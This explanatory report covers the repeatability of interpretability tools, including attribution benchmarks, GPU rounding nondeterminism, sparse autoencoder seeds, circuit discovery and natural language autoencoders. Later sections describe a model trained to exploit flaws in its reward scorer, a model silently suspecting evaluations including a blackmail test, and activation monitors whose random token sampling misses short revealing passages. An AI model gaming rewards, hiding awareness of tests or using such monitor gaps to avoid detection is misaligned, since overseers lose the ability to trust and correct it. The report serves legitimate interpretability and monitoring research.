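Sankarapu and colleagues compared DLBacktrace with other methods on three tasks: explaining a small neural network's predictions for 1,024 Lending Club loans, an image classifier's predictions for 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, and a language model's judgements of whether sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset were positive or negative. The table shows DLBacktrace's results next to the best result from another method.

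| Data | Measure | DLBacktrace | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | "MPRT" (lower is better) | 0.562 | 0.684 (SHAP) |
| Loans | Complexity (lower is better) | 2.201 | 1.234 (SHAP) |
| Images | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.199 | 0.018 (SmoothGrad) |
| Images | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.617 | 154 (input gradient) |
| Images | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.249 (Grad-CAM) |
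| Text | Delta AUC (higher is better) | 15.3 | 53.5 (integrated gradients) |

DLBacktrace's most favourable results are on images. It scored 0.199 on faithfulness correlation, which measures how well an explanation's scores predict the change in the model's output when someone alters the features. The four alternatives scored between 0.009 and 0.018. But 0.199 is still a weak correlation, accounting for only about 4% of the variation. The classifier was also right on only 76% of test images, which is poor for this dataset, and the paper says that weak models tend to have unstable explanations.

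The gap in max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, is so large that it may reflect the test more than the methods. All four alternatives produced infinite values in some batches, and the paper's table averages only the finite ones. Infinite values often come from dividing by a number close to zero. The test also changes the input at random, so its results contain sampling noise even though the method being tested is deterministic, and the paper gives no error bars.

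On text, DLBacktrace ranked fourth of seven methods by Delta AUC. This metric compares how the model's confidence changes when the least relevant words are masked first with how it changes when the most relevant words are masked first. A good explanation produces a large gap between the two. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and a method based on attention all produced larger gaps than DLBacktrace. The paper nevertheless concludes that DLBacktrace performs better across various types of model.

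It is unclear what the loan benchmark measures. The paper expands MPRT as "Maximal Perturbation Robustness Test" and defines it as how far an input can change before the explanation changes significantly. By that definition, higher values should be better, but the paper treats lower values as better. It also reports a separate value for each of the network's four layers, which makes little sense for a test that alters the input.

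MPRT usually stands for the model parameter randomisation test, which scrambles the network's weights, one layer or several at a time, and checks how similar the new explanation is to the old one. Low similarity is good, because an explanation of a model should change when scrambling breaks the model. The paper's layout and its preference for low values both fit this test. If the software computed this test, the result shows that DLBacktrace's scores depend more on the weights than those of SHAP or LIME do. That dependence is useful, but it is different from robustness to changes in the input.

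Besides leaving repeatability untested, the benchmarks include no other relevance propagation method, so they can't show whether DLBacktrace improves on its closest relatives.

The developers have a commercial interest in these results because they work for AryaXAI, which offers the library as open-source software but also promotes it to businesses. The company's event page, *Inside the Black Box*, presents the method's determinism as a benefit for "mission-critical" operations. A later paper by two of the developers and a colleague is more cautious. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) repeats that DLBacktrace is deterministic and needs no baseline, but says it is still hard to tell real insight into a model from a plausible story.

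### Why the same calculation can give different numbers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,230 one at a time, it gets 1,234 each time, rounds it to 1,230, and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

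A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many cores and then combines the partial sums. Some GPU programs (kernels) let each core add its partial sum to the total as soon as it finishes. The cores can finish in a different order each time, so two identical runs can give different totals.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues measured this effect in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024). The results of nine PyTorch operations varied between runs, and the average variation for each was at most about five parts per million. When they reran one trained network on the same data, about 12% of the output numbers changed, by an average of about three parts per million.

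According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a language model doesn't normally use such kernels to compute its output, but the backward pass of FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, commonly uses one. Gradient explanations need the backward pass, so a language model's input gradient can vary between identical runs that produce the same output, even though the method has no random step. A widely used alternative implementation of the backward pass avoids the problem but needs 40% more arithmetic.

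The number of requests that a server handles together (the batch size) can also change the order of addition. Kernels split up their sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the cores busy. The same request can therefore give slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason language model services give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one).

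*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reports that a lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions. They all shared the first 102 tokens and began to differ at the 103rd. When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that generate images. Exact reruns always produced identical images. But nearly every image changed when they generated it in a batch instead of alone, with the same prompt and seed. For one model, none of 100 pairs matched, and many of the differences were large. Another model produced the same images either way at two of its three precision settings. A developer who runs an explanation twice on one idle computer could likewise get identical scores and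 still get different ones in a live service.

Changing the type of GPU can also change a model's output. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran three language models on four sets of problems at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the problems, 31% to 100% of the answers differed in wording between at least two of three GPU types. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's responses.

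Single calculations are much more stable than long texts. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) compared the same matrix multiplication done alone and in a batch of 16. The numbers differed slightly, but the largest of the 1,024 outputs stayed the same in all 10,000 trials. In a long text, small errors have thousands of chances to change a token, and each changed token affects everything after it.

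### How far can rounding move an attribution score?

None of these hardware studies measured attribution scores, so we have to estimate the effect on scores from the formulas. In relevance propagation with signed shares, the effect depends on how close the contributions come to cancelling.

Suppose a unit with no bias has contributions of 6.00 and −5.99 and receives a relevance of 1. The contributions sum to 0.01, so the scores are 6.00/0.01 = 600 and −5.99/0.01 = −599. If a rounding error of 0.001, tiny compared with the contributions, raises the total to 0.011, the first score falls by 9%, to about 545.

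In general, a relative error ε in the contributions can change the total, and so the scores, by up to about

ε × (sum of the contributions' sizes) / (size of the total)

The magnification is 11.99/0.01, or about 1,200, for this unit and 11/3, or about 4, for the earlier unit with contributions of 6 and −4 and a bias of 1. Yashwanth found relative differences of roughly one part in 1,000 to one part in 10,000 for 16-bit numbers. An error of one part in 10,000 would change the first unit's scores by up to 12% and the second unit's by less than 0.04%.

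The effect of rounding therefore depends heavily on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 6 are about 0.0000005 apart, and an error of one step would change the score of 600 by only 0.03. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, numbers near 6 are about 0.03 apart. The contribution of −5.99 would round to −6.00, making the total zero and the scores undefined.

This is most likely to cause trouble at the output, where the user sets the starting relevance. Deeper in a ReLU network, a unit with a total of 0.01 passes on only 0.01, so it usually receives very little relevance, and the two small numbers largely cancel. At the output of a yes-or-no classifier, a total near zero means the decision is borderline. So the least stable scores could be for these decisions, which people are especially likely to dispute.

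DLBacktrace's contrastive mode has a different weakness near zero, because its rule depends on the sign of the total. If all the starting relevance supports the prediction, the positive contributions get all of it when the total is slightly above zero, but rounding that pushes the total slightly below zero gives it all to the negative contributions. In the default mode, unsigned shares would avoid the magnification, since the denominator would be 11.99 instead of 0.01. Whether DLBacktrace is sensitive to rounding therefore depends partly on how the library handles the puzzling minus sign.

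The input gradient can jump in a similar way. A unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a gradient of (1, −1) when x₁ is slightly larger than x₂ and (0, 0) when it is slightly smaller. When the two inputs are nearly equal, a rounding error would barely affect the output but could switch the gradient between these two values.

Away from such points, rounding should matter far less than sampling. Drawing a new random background of 100 images changed Hentschel's Shapley scores by about 10%, while the results of the PyTorch operations varied by a few parts per million. Rounding could still swap the ranks of two features whose scores are almost exactly tied.

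Rounding can change the text a language model generates, so an investigator who asks the model to write its answer again may end up explaining a different answer. It is safer to store the original text and have the model process it again without generating anything new.

### What it costs to get identical numbers

To make scores repeatable, the DLBacktrace library supplements its algorithm by automatically turning on deterministic GPU operations and fixing the random seeds, according to its page on PyPI, the main index of Python software. The page gives a default starting relevance of 100, whereas the example in the paper uses 1. Scores computed with these two settings differ by a factor of 100 even if everything else is identical, so an operator should record the setting.

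Deterministic operations can be much slower than nondeterministic ones. In tests by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, one operation took 161 microseconds instead of 13, and running a small network took 3.9 milliseconds instead of 2.2. They also got an error when they requested a deterministic version of another operation in PyTorch, and they warn that PyTorch's documentation may be wrong or incomplete.

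Even with these settings, the batch size can still affect the numbers. If a busy server makes a prediction as part of a batch and a separate program explains it later, one case at a time, the explanation could describe a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the decision. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by adding numbers in the same order for any batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues, they make matrix multiplication about 20% slower. A post on OpenAI's developer forum about *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* says that one whole task took 42 seconds with them instead of 26.

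These kernels don't guarantee the same numbers on another type of GPU. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits made differences between GPUs rare in tests by Cooper and colleagues, but didn't eliminate them. Their own system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition and avoids the GPU's fastest arithmetic units, which round differently from one generation to the next. With ReproFuse, the linear layers, which do most of a language model's arithmetic, gave identical results on all three GPU types. It was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the previous 32-bit method. In one of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, a single answer still differed, because ReproFuse doesn't control the order of addition in the attention layers.

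An organisation can also use the same GPU type, drivers and libraries every time. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that does this so that outsiders can check a language model's answers. Each request specifies the GPU type, driver version, software package and seed, and the service also uses batch-invariant kernels. A checker reruns the request and compares the two answers byte by byte. The organisation has to keep the old hardware and software available for as long as anyone might want to replay a decision. Alves and colleagues say that CPUs can also give reproducible results, but run 10 to 100 times more slowly than GPUs.

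Pinning the hardware doesn't help if the input changes unnoticed. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt template inserted the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed up to 38% of the answers, which looked just like a hardware problem. To replay an explanation, an organisation therefore needs the exact text that reached the model, including anything the software added.

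Most monitors can tolerate small numerical differences between runs if the operator knows how large they are. Mahale recommends replaying unchanged cases first and not reporting any effect smaller than the differences that appear. For attribution scores, an operator could compute scores for the same few hundred inputs one at a time, in batches of several sizes, and on each type of GPU in use. The inputs should include some borderline predictions, where rounding is likely to matter most. The largest change in any score then gives the minimum size of change that should trigger an alert. This test takes much less work than making every kernel deterministic.

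## How repeatable are the tools that read a language model's internal activity?

Attribution scores link a model's output to its inputs, while some other tools read the numbers the model computes in between. At each layer, a language model represents every token of text as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Researchers want to know what information these numbers hold, such as whether they mark the text as a likely test of the model.

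Researchers usually have to fit these tools before using them, and results can vary at either stage. The fitting may depend on a random seed and a set of training texts, and later use may involve new random draws. LIME fits a new surrogate model for every explanation, so rerunning it shows the variation from fitting. A tool that is fitted once and then frozen can give identical readings on every run, but rerunning it doesn't show what a second fitting would have produced.

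The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's interpretability team, is a simple example of a frozen tool. A Jacobian is a table of gradients showing how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions and uses the average as a fixed linear map to read out the concepts a layer represents.

In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, the gradient is (3, 2) at the input (2, 3) and (0, 1) at (1, 0), so a lens averaged over these two inputs would use (1.5, 1.5). If the second input were (0, 1) instead, the average would be (2, 1). Each lens gives the same reading every time, but whether the two features count equally depends on which inputs (texts, for a language model) are averaged.

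Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations and fits a separate Jacobian to each group. It then combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. It also uses relevance propagation in the backward passes. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. The J++ lens is still one fixed map per layer, but it depends on the grouping and the learned weights as well as the texts.

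### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ·eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is how strongly it is active (zero for most features), and b is a constant. An encoder calculates the zᵢ, and a decoder stores the directions. Training adjusts both to make the sum match h as closely as possible. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to describe what those texts have in common.

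In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested some researchers' hope that sparse autoencoders would list all the features a model truly uses. They trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Because features have no natural order, they used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing between the features of two autoencoders. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

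Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Two with 32,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features, while longer training increased the overlap.

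Many of the unshared features seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the feature was active. The feature it was paired with in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably have missed the first feature.

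Initialising autoencoders with the same seed can make their features look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers of that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the team's success probably depended on the shared seed.

### Which features change?

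To study the features that fail to reappear, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a feature pointing in a similar direction. This share averaged about 75%. Roughly 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

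An average of 75% is consistent with the 30% for Llama. The Llama autoencoder had eight times as many features and was trained on a much larger model, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features, then sets of unstable features four times as large, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. Unstable features also tended to track surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

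However, these tests measure average importance. A feature that is active only when a model is deceiving someone could matter a lot to a safety team, but removing it would barely change the average reconstruction.

Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional part of an activation with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to each other. The highest cosine similarity between any direction in the first set and any in the second is 0.67, so under the 0.7 rule the two autoencoders share no features. Yet both can reproduce every point in the space. For the activation (4, 4, 1), the first gives feature strengths of 4, 4 and 1, while the second gives 5, 2 and 2. A user would see two equally strong leading features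 with the first autoencoder but only one with the second.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2, where the unstable features from one seed spanned nearly the same space as those from another, though the individual directions differed. They also built artificial data from 80 unrestricted features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in real models.

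Stability depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The table compares four types on the same layer of GPT-2, with similar numbers of active features. The last column gives the share of the variation in the activations that each type reproduces.

| Type | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
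| TopK, which keeps the k strongest features | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of k | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 0.876 |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |

The ReLU autoencoder is the most repeatable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Training a TopK autoencoder for longer improves repeatability only up to a point, since about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

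Stability tests can also reveal failures that plausible descriptions hide. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared with a new seed.

One method for making an autoencoder less dependent on its seed is to pool the features from several runs, remove near-duplicates, keep the features that reappear most often and train the result briefly. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several autoencoders to produce one.

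A company that keeps using one frozen autoencoder avoids most of this variation, but retraining the autoencoder, perhaps after updating the language model, brings it back. If a team was monitoring ten typical features of the Llama autoencoder, or using them as training rewards, only about three would have a close counterpart after retraining with a new seed, even if the language model hadn't changed.

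### Circuits depend on the prompts

Circuit discovery looks for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after a plural noun. A researcher starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". The model's components pass numbers to each other along connections called edges. To score an edge, the researcher runs the first prompt but replaces what that edge carries with its value from the second:

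score of an edge = output with the replacement − output without it

The researcher averages the scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages as the circuit. Exact scoring takes a separate run for each edge, so most researchers use a faster gradient-based approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts in each pair, much as integrated gradients does.

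With fixed prompts and settings, the standard procedure has no random step, but new prompts can produce a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much edge scores in GPT-2 vary from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean even for exact scores, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Because the circuit is built from the top-scoring edges, small differences in the average scores can change which edges are included. The same thing can happen in LIME's feature selection when two features are nearly tied for the last place.

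To see the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed (a bootstrap). They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. The index averaged 0.56 over their models and tasks. Two circuits of the same size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The index was higher when they generated entirely new datasets (about 0.79) or rephrased the prompts (about 0.80).

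Repeated draws from one dataset gave less stable circuits than new datasets did, which is odd because the two approaches should produce about the same sampling error for datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. But other differences may have contributed, such as the size of the datasets or the mix of tasks. The mix differed because they didn't rephrase the prompts for the verb agreement task.

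The settings mattered even more in some cases. For a small Llama model on a task about comparing years, one combination of settings gave a circuit with a Jaccard index of only 0.086 against the most typical circuit. On another task, identifying which person in a sentence receives something, the index fell as low as 0.071. This result is weaker evidence, because the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the inputs. Circuits that reproduce a behaviour this badly could easily differ from each other even if circuits that work would be similar.

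Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its Jaccard index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They call this threshold tentative, and their own average was 0.56.

### Three reasons why circuits vary

New prompts, new wording and differences between individual cases can each make circuit discovery look unstable, and they call for different responses. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) study these three causes separately in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

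*Resampling variance* is the change in a circuit when a researcher draws new prompts of the same kind. Wu and colleagues reduce it with a better scoring rule, which they call CEAP. EAP-IG takes the average gradient along the path between the two prompts and multiplies it by the total change in what an edge carries. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change at that step:

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) · (1/K) · Σₖ gₖ

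CEAP: Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the value on the edge at step k, gₖ is the gradient of the output with respect to that value, K is the number of steps, and k runs from 0 to K − 1.

CEAP and EAP-IG can rank edges differently. Suppose the output is a² + 0.8b, and as t goes from 0 to 1 between one prompt and the other, a equals t² and b equals t. The first term rises by 1 and the second by 0.8, so a matters more. With many small steps, CEAP scores a at 1 and b at 0.8. EAP-IG also scores b at 0.8, but it scores a at only 0.67 and so ranks b first, because it gives early gradients the same weight as later ones even though a hardly changes in the early steps.

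Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks the parts of such a sum correctly. They also ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well.

*Rephrasing variance* is the change in a circuit when the wording changes. Better scoring can't remove it, because the model uses different edges for different sentence templates. In GPT-2, the templates for verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. In one case, when Wu and colleagues took a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs and applied it to a different sentence, the model favoured singular verbs.

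This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after rephrasing. The difference may be because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. If each dataset contains a similar mix of templates, the averages can agree even if no single template uses the average circuit.

Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can test every possible wording. Training models to have fewer connections didn't clearly solve the problem, because it increased the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks as well as between circuits for different templates.

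*Sample-wise variance* is a difference in how well one circuit appears to work on different prompts. The usual measure is

unfaithfulness = |1 − (effect in the circuit / effect in the full model)|

where the effect is how much the output changes between the two prompts in a pair. If the full model's effect is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.4, unfaithfulness is 0.2. If the effects are 0.005 and 0.055, it is 10, even though the gap is only half as large. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values, including one of about 80, usually came from dividing by a very small effect, and they call this variance largely benign.

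This is only partly an artefact of the formula. When the effect was small, its causes were spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two models that both start as copies of the language model under study.

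1. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. It samples each token at temperature 1, so a rerun usually gives different text.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them.

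The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

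The verbaliser's wording changes with each new random draw, and its fitting affects what it can describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an autoencoder fitted just before the middle layer mentioned this motive. Descriptions from autoencoders fitted two-thirds of the way through the model didn't, although they often mentioned specific flaws.

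The descriptions can be useful even though they vary. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began answering in Russian. This led the team to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. Those examples are strong evidence because they don't depend on the autoencoder being right.

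But the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that didn't appear in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee more accurate descriptions.

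The reconstructor can help identify false claims, but only weakly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one. The difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

### Repetition as evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

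Suppose a true claim appears in 60% of descriptions and an invented one in 20%, and a user thinks a particular claim is equally likely to be true or invented. If the claim appears in all three of three independent descriptions, the odds that it is true rise to (0.6/0.2)³ = 27 to 1, or about 96%. However, all the descriptions come from the same verbaliser. If it adds a particular false detail to 60% of them, that detail is as likely as a true claim to appear in all three, so the repetition is not evidence that it is true.

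Setting the temperature to zero would have the same drawback as fixing a seed, since any invented detail would reappear in almost every rerun. Comparing neighbouring tokens would still help, because their activations differ.

In a steering experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced the sampling noise by averaging over five descriptions of the same activation. They edited each description, converted it back into an activation and used the average change to alter the model's behaviour.

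Researchers can check claims about the input text against the text itself, but they have no such record of what a model was thinking. So repetition may be a less reliable guide to whether claims about its thoughts are true.

### Monitors in production

According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The interpretability team wants them because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

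Sampling can affect this kind of monitoring, as in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that tried to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. For each response, they picked 50 tokens at random, generated a description for each, and flagged the response if any description indicated suspicion. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

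The method did worse on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where it detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed suspicion. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the relevant passage was short. If 1% of a response's tokens reveal a suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 60% of the time.

Reading every token would avoid these misses but raise more false alarms. Suppose each description has a 0.1% chance of wrongly indicating a suspicion, and these errors are independent. In responses of 2,000 tokens, checking 50 tokens would give a false alarm in about 5% of responses, and checking every token would give a false alarm in about 86%. A monitor that reads every token would therefore need a stricter rule, such as raising an alarm only when the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens indicate the same suspicion.

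## Does a training loop need deterministic explanations?

Developers can use explanations to change how a model trains. They can penalise the model for relying on the wrong features, or reward it according to the output of a probe, which is a small classifier that detects a concept in the model's internal activity. They can also use a score to decide whether to remove a unit from the network or an example from the training data.

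Sankarapu and colleagues conclude that determinism makes DLBacktrace suitable for training workflows. But a little noise in explanations should mostly do little harm when they are used for penalties or rewards. Training changes a model's weights in thousands of small steps, each based on a random batch of examples, and the errors in those steps largely cancel, so a little more noise in each step should matter little. This reasoning fails for decisions that a training run makes only once.

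### Penalising attribution scores

Ordinary training minimises a loss, which measures the model's errors. An attribution penalty adds a second term:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · penalty(attribution scores)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In an early version from 2017, Ross and colleagues penalised the input gradients of features that people had marked as irrelevant. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, extended the idea to relationships between scores. Their penalties encourage neighbouring pixels or related genes to have similar scores, or a few features to get most of the credit.

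They wanted to use integrated gradients, but training would have to repeat its 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example at every step. An earlier team had found that this could make training 30 times slower. Erion and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed baseline and the fixed points on the line with random draws, and called the result expected gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ]

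Here x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A developer chooses how many draws, k, to average at each step. Erion and colleagues argue that k = 1 is enough, because the noise averages out over many training steps. A single draw adds only one gradient calculation per step. They used k = 1 for images, k = 10 for gene data and k = 100 for a small health dataset, where the draws covered the whole training set.

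In the gene experiment, which predicted how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs, the penalty on expected gradients improved the predictions. The same penalty on plain gradients, which are deterministic, did not improve them significantly. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the image penalty more than doubled accuracy when the test images were very noisy, but it reduced accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%.

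### What noise adds to a penalty

Noisy scores can have the right average and still give the wrong average penalty. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), the score for x₁ is 1.5 with the reference (1, 0) and 4 with (0, 1), so its mean is 2.75. If we penalise the square of this score, the mean score gives a penalty of 2.75² = 7.5625, but sampling one of the two references at random each time gives an average penalty of (1.5² + 4²)/2 = 9.125.

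- If we average the two scores first, the penalty is 2.75² = 7.56.
- If we pick one reference at random, the expected penalty is (1.5² + 4²)/2 = 9.13.

The difference of 1.56 is the variance of the score. In general, for a noisy score φ̂,

E[φ̂²] = (E[φ̂])² + Var(φ̂)

More training steps don't remove the variance term, because every step's expected penalty includes it. The loss therefore penalises noise as well as reliance on the feature. Averaging k independent references at each step divides the extra term by k, so ten references reduce it to 0.16. (These figures average exactly over α. Drawing one random α as well raises the variance to 2.60 and the expected penalty to 10.17.)

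The extra term is often harmless. If the goal is to make a model ignore x₁, a model that succeeds gives x₁ a score of 0 with every reference, so the variance is also 0. In a linear model, the noise only makes the penalty stronger. Feature i's score with one reference is βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient. If the feature has variance σ² in the data, the average squared score is

βᵢ²σ² · (1 + 1/k)

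compared with βᵢ²σ² when the whole dataset serves as the reference. With k = 1 the penalty doubles, which has the same effect as doubling λ. Developers usually choose λ by trying several values, so they would compensate for this without noticing.

The variance term can be useful. Suppose a feature's score is +2 with half of the references and −2 with the other half. The mean is 0, so a penalty on the mean would ignore the feature even though the model uses it. Squaring the score from each random draw before averaging would give a penalty of 4. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define their penalty this way in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, so it includes the variance by design.

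Noise is a bigger problem when a penalty compares features. The health penalty used by Erion and colleagues favours models in which a few features have large absolute scores and the rest have scores near zero. Noise inflates the absolute scores of unused features, as it does in a live monitor, so a model can look less sparse than it is.

A developer who wants to penalise exactly the square of the mean can draw two references independently and multiply the two scores. In the running example, the four equally likely products are 2.25, 6, 6 and 16, which average 7.56. The penalty is still random, but it no longer has the extra term.

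### Networks that need only one gradient

Hesse and colleagues avoid the random draws by using networks where doubling the inputs doubles the output. For these networks, one gradient calculation gives the exact integrated gradients scores for a baseline of zero.

To test this in training, Hesse and colleagues repeated the health experiment, in which a model predicts whether a person will be alive in ten years. They trained on 200 random samples of 100 people each. When each method was limited to one gradient calculation, theirs gave the best predictions. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match it and did slightly better with more.

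So the noise from a single reference did not fully average out here. But determinism can't be the whole explanation, since plain gradients are also deterministic and did worse than the new method. Hesse and colleagues also weakened the comparison by choosing λ for expected gradients with one reference and keeping it when they added more, although the number of references affects the strength of the penalty.

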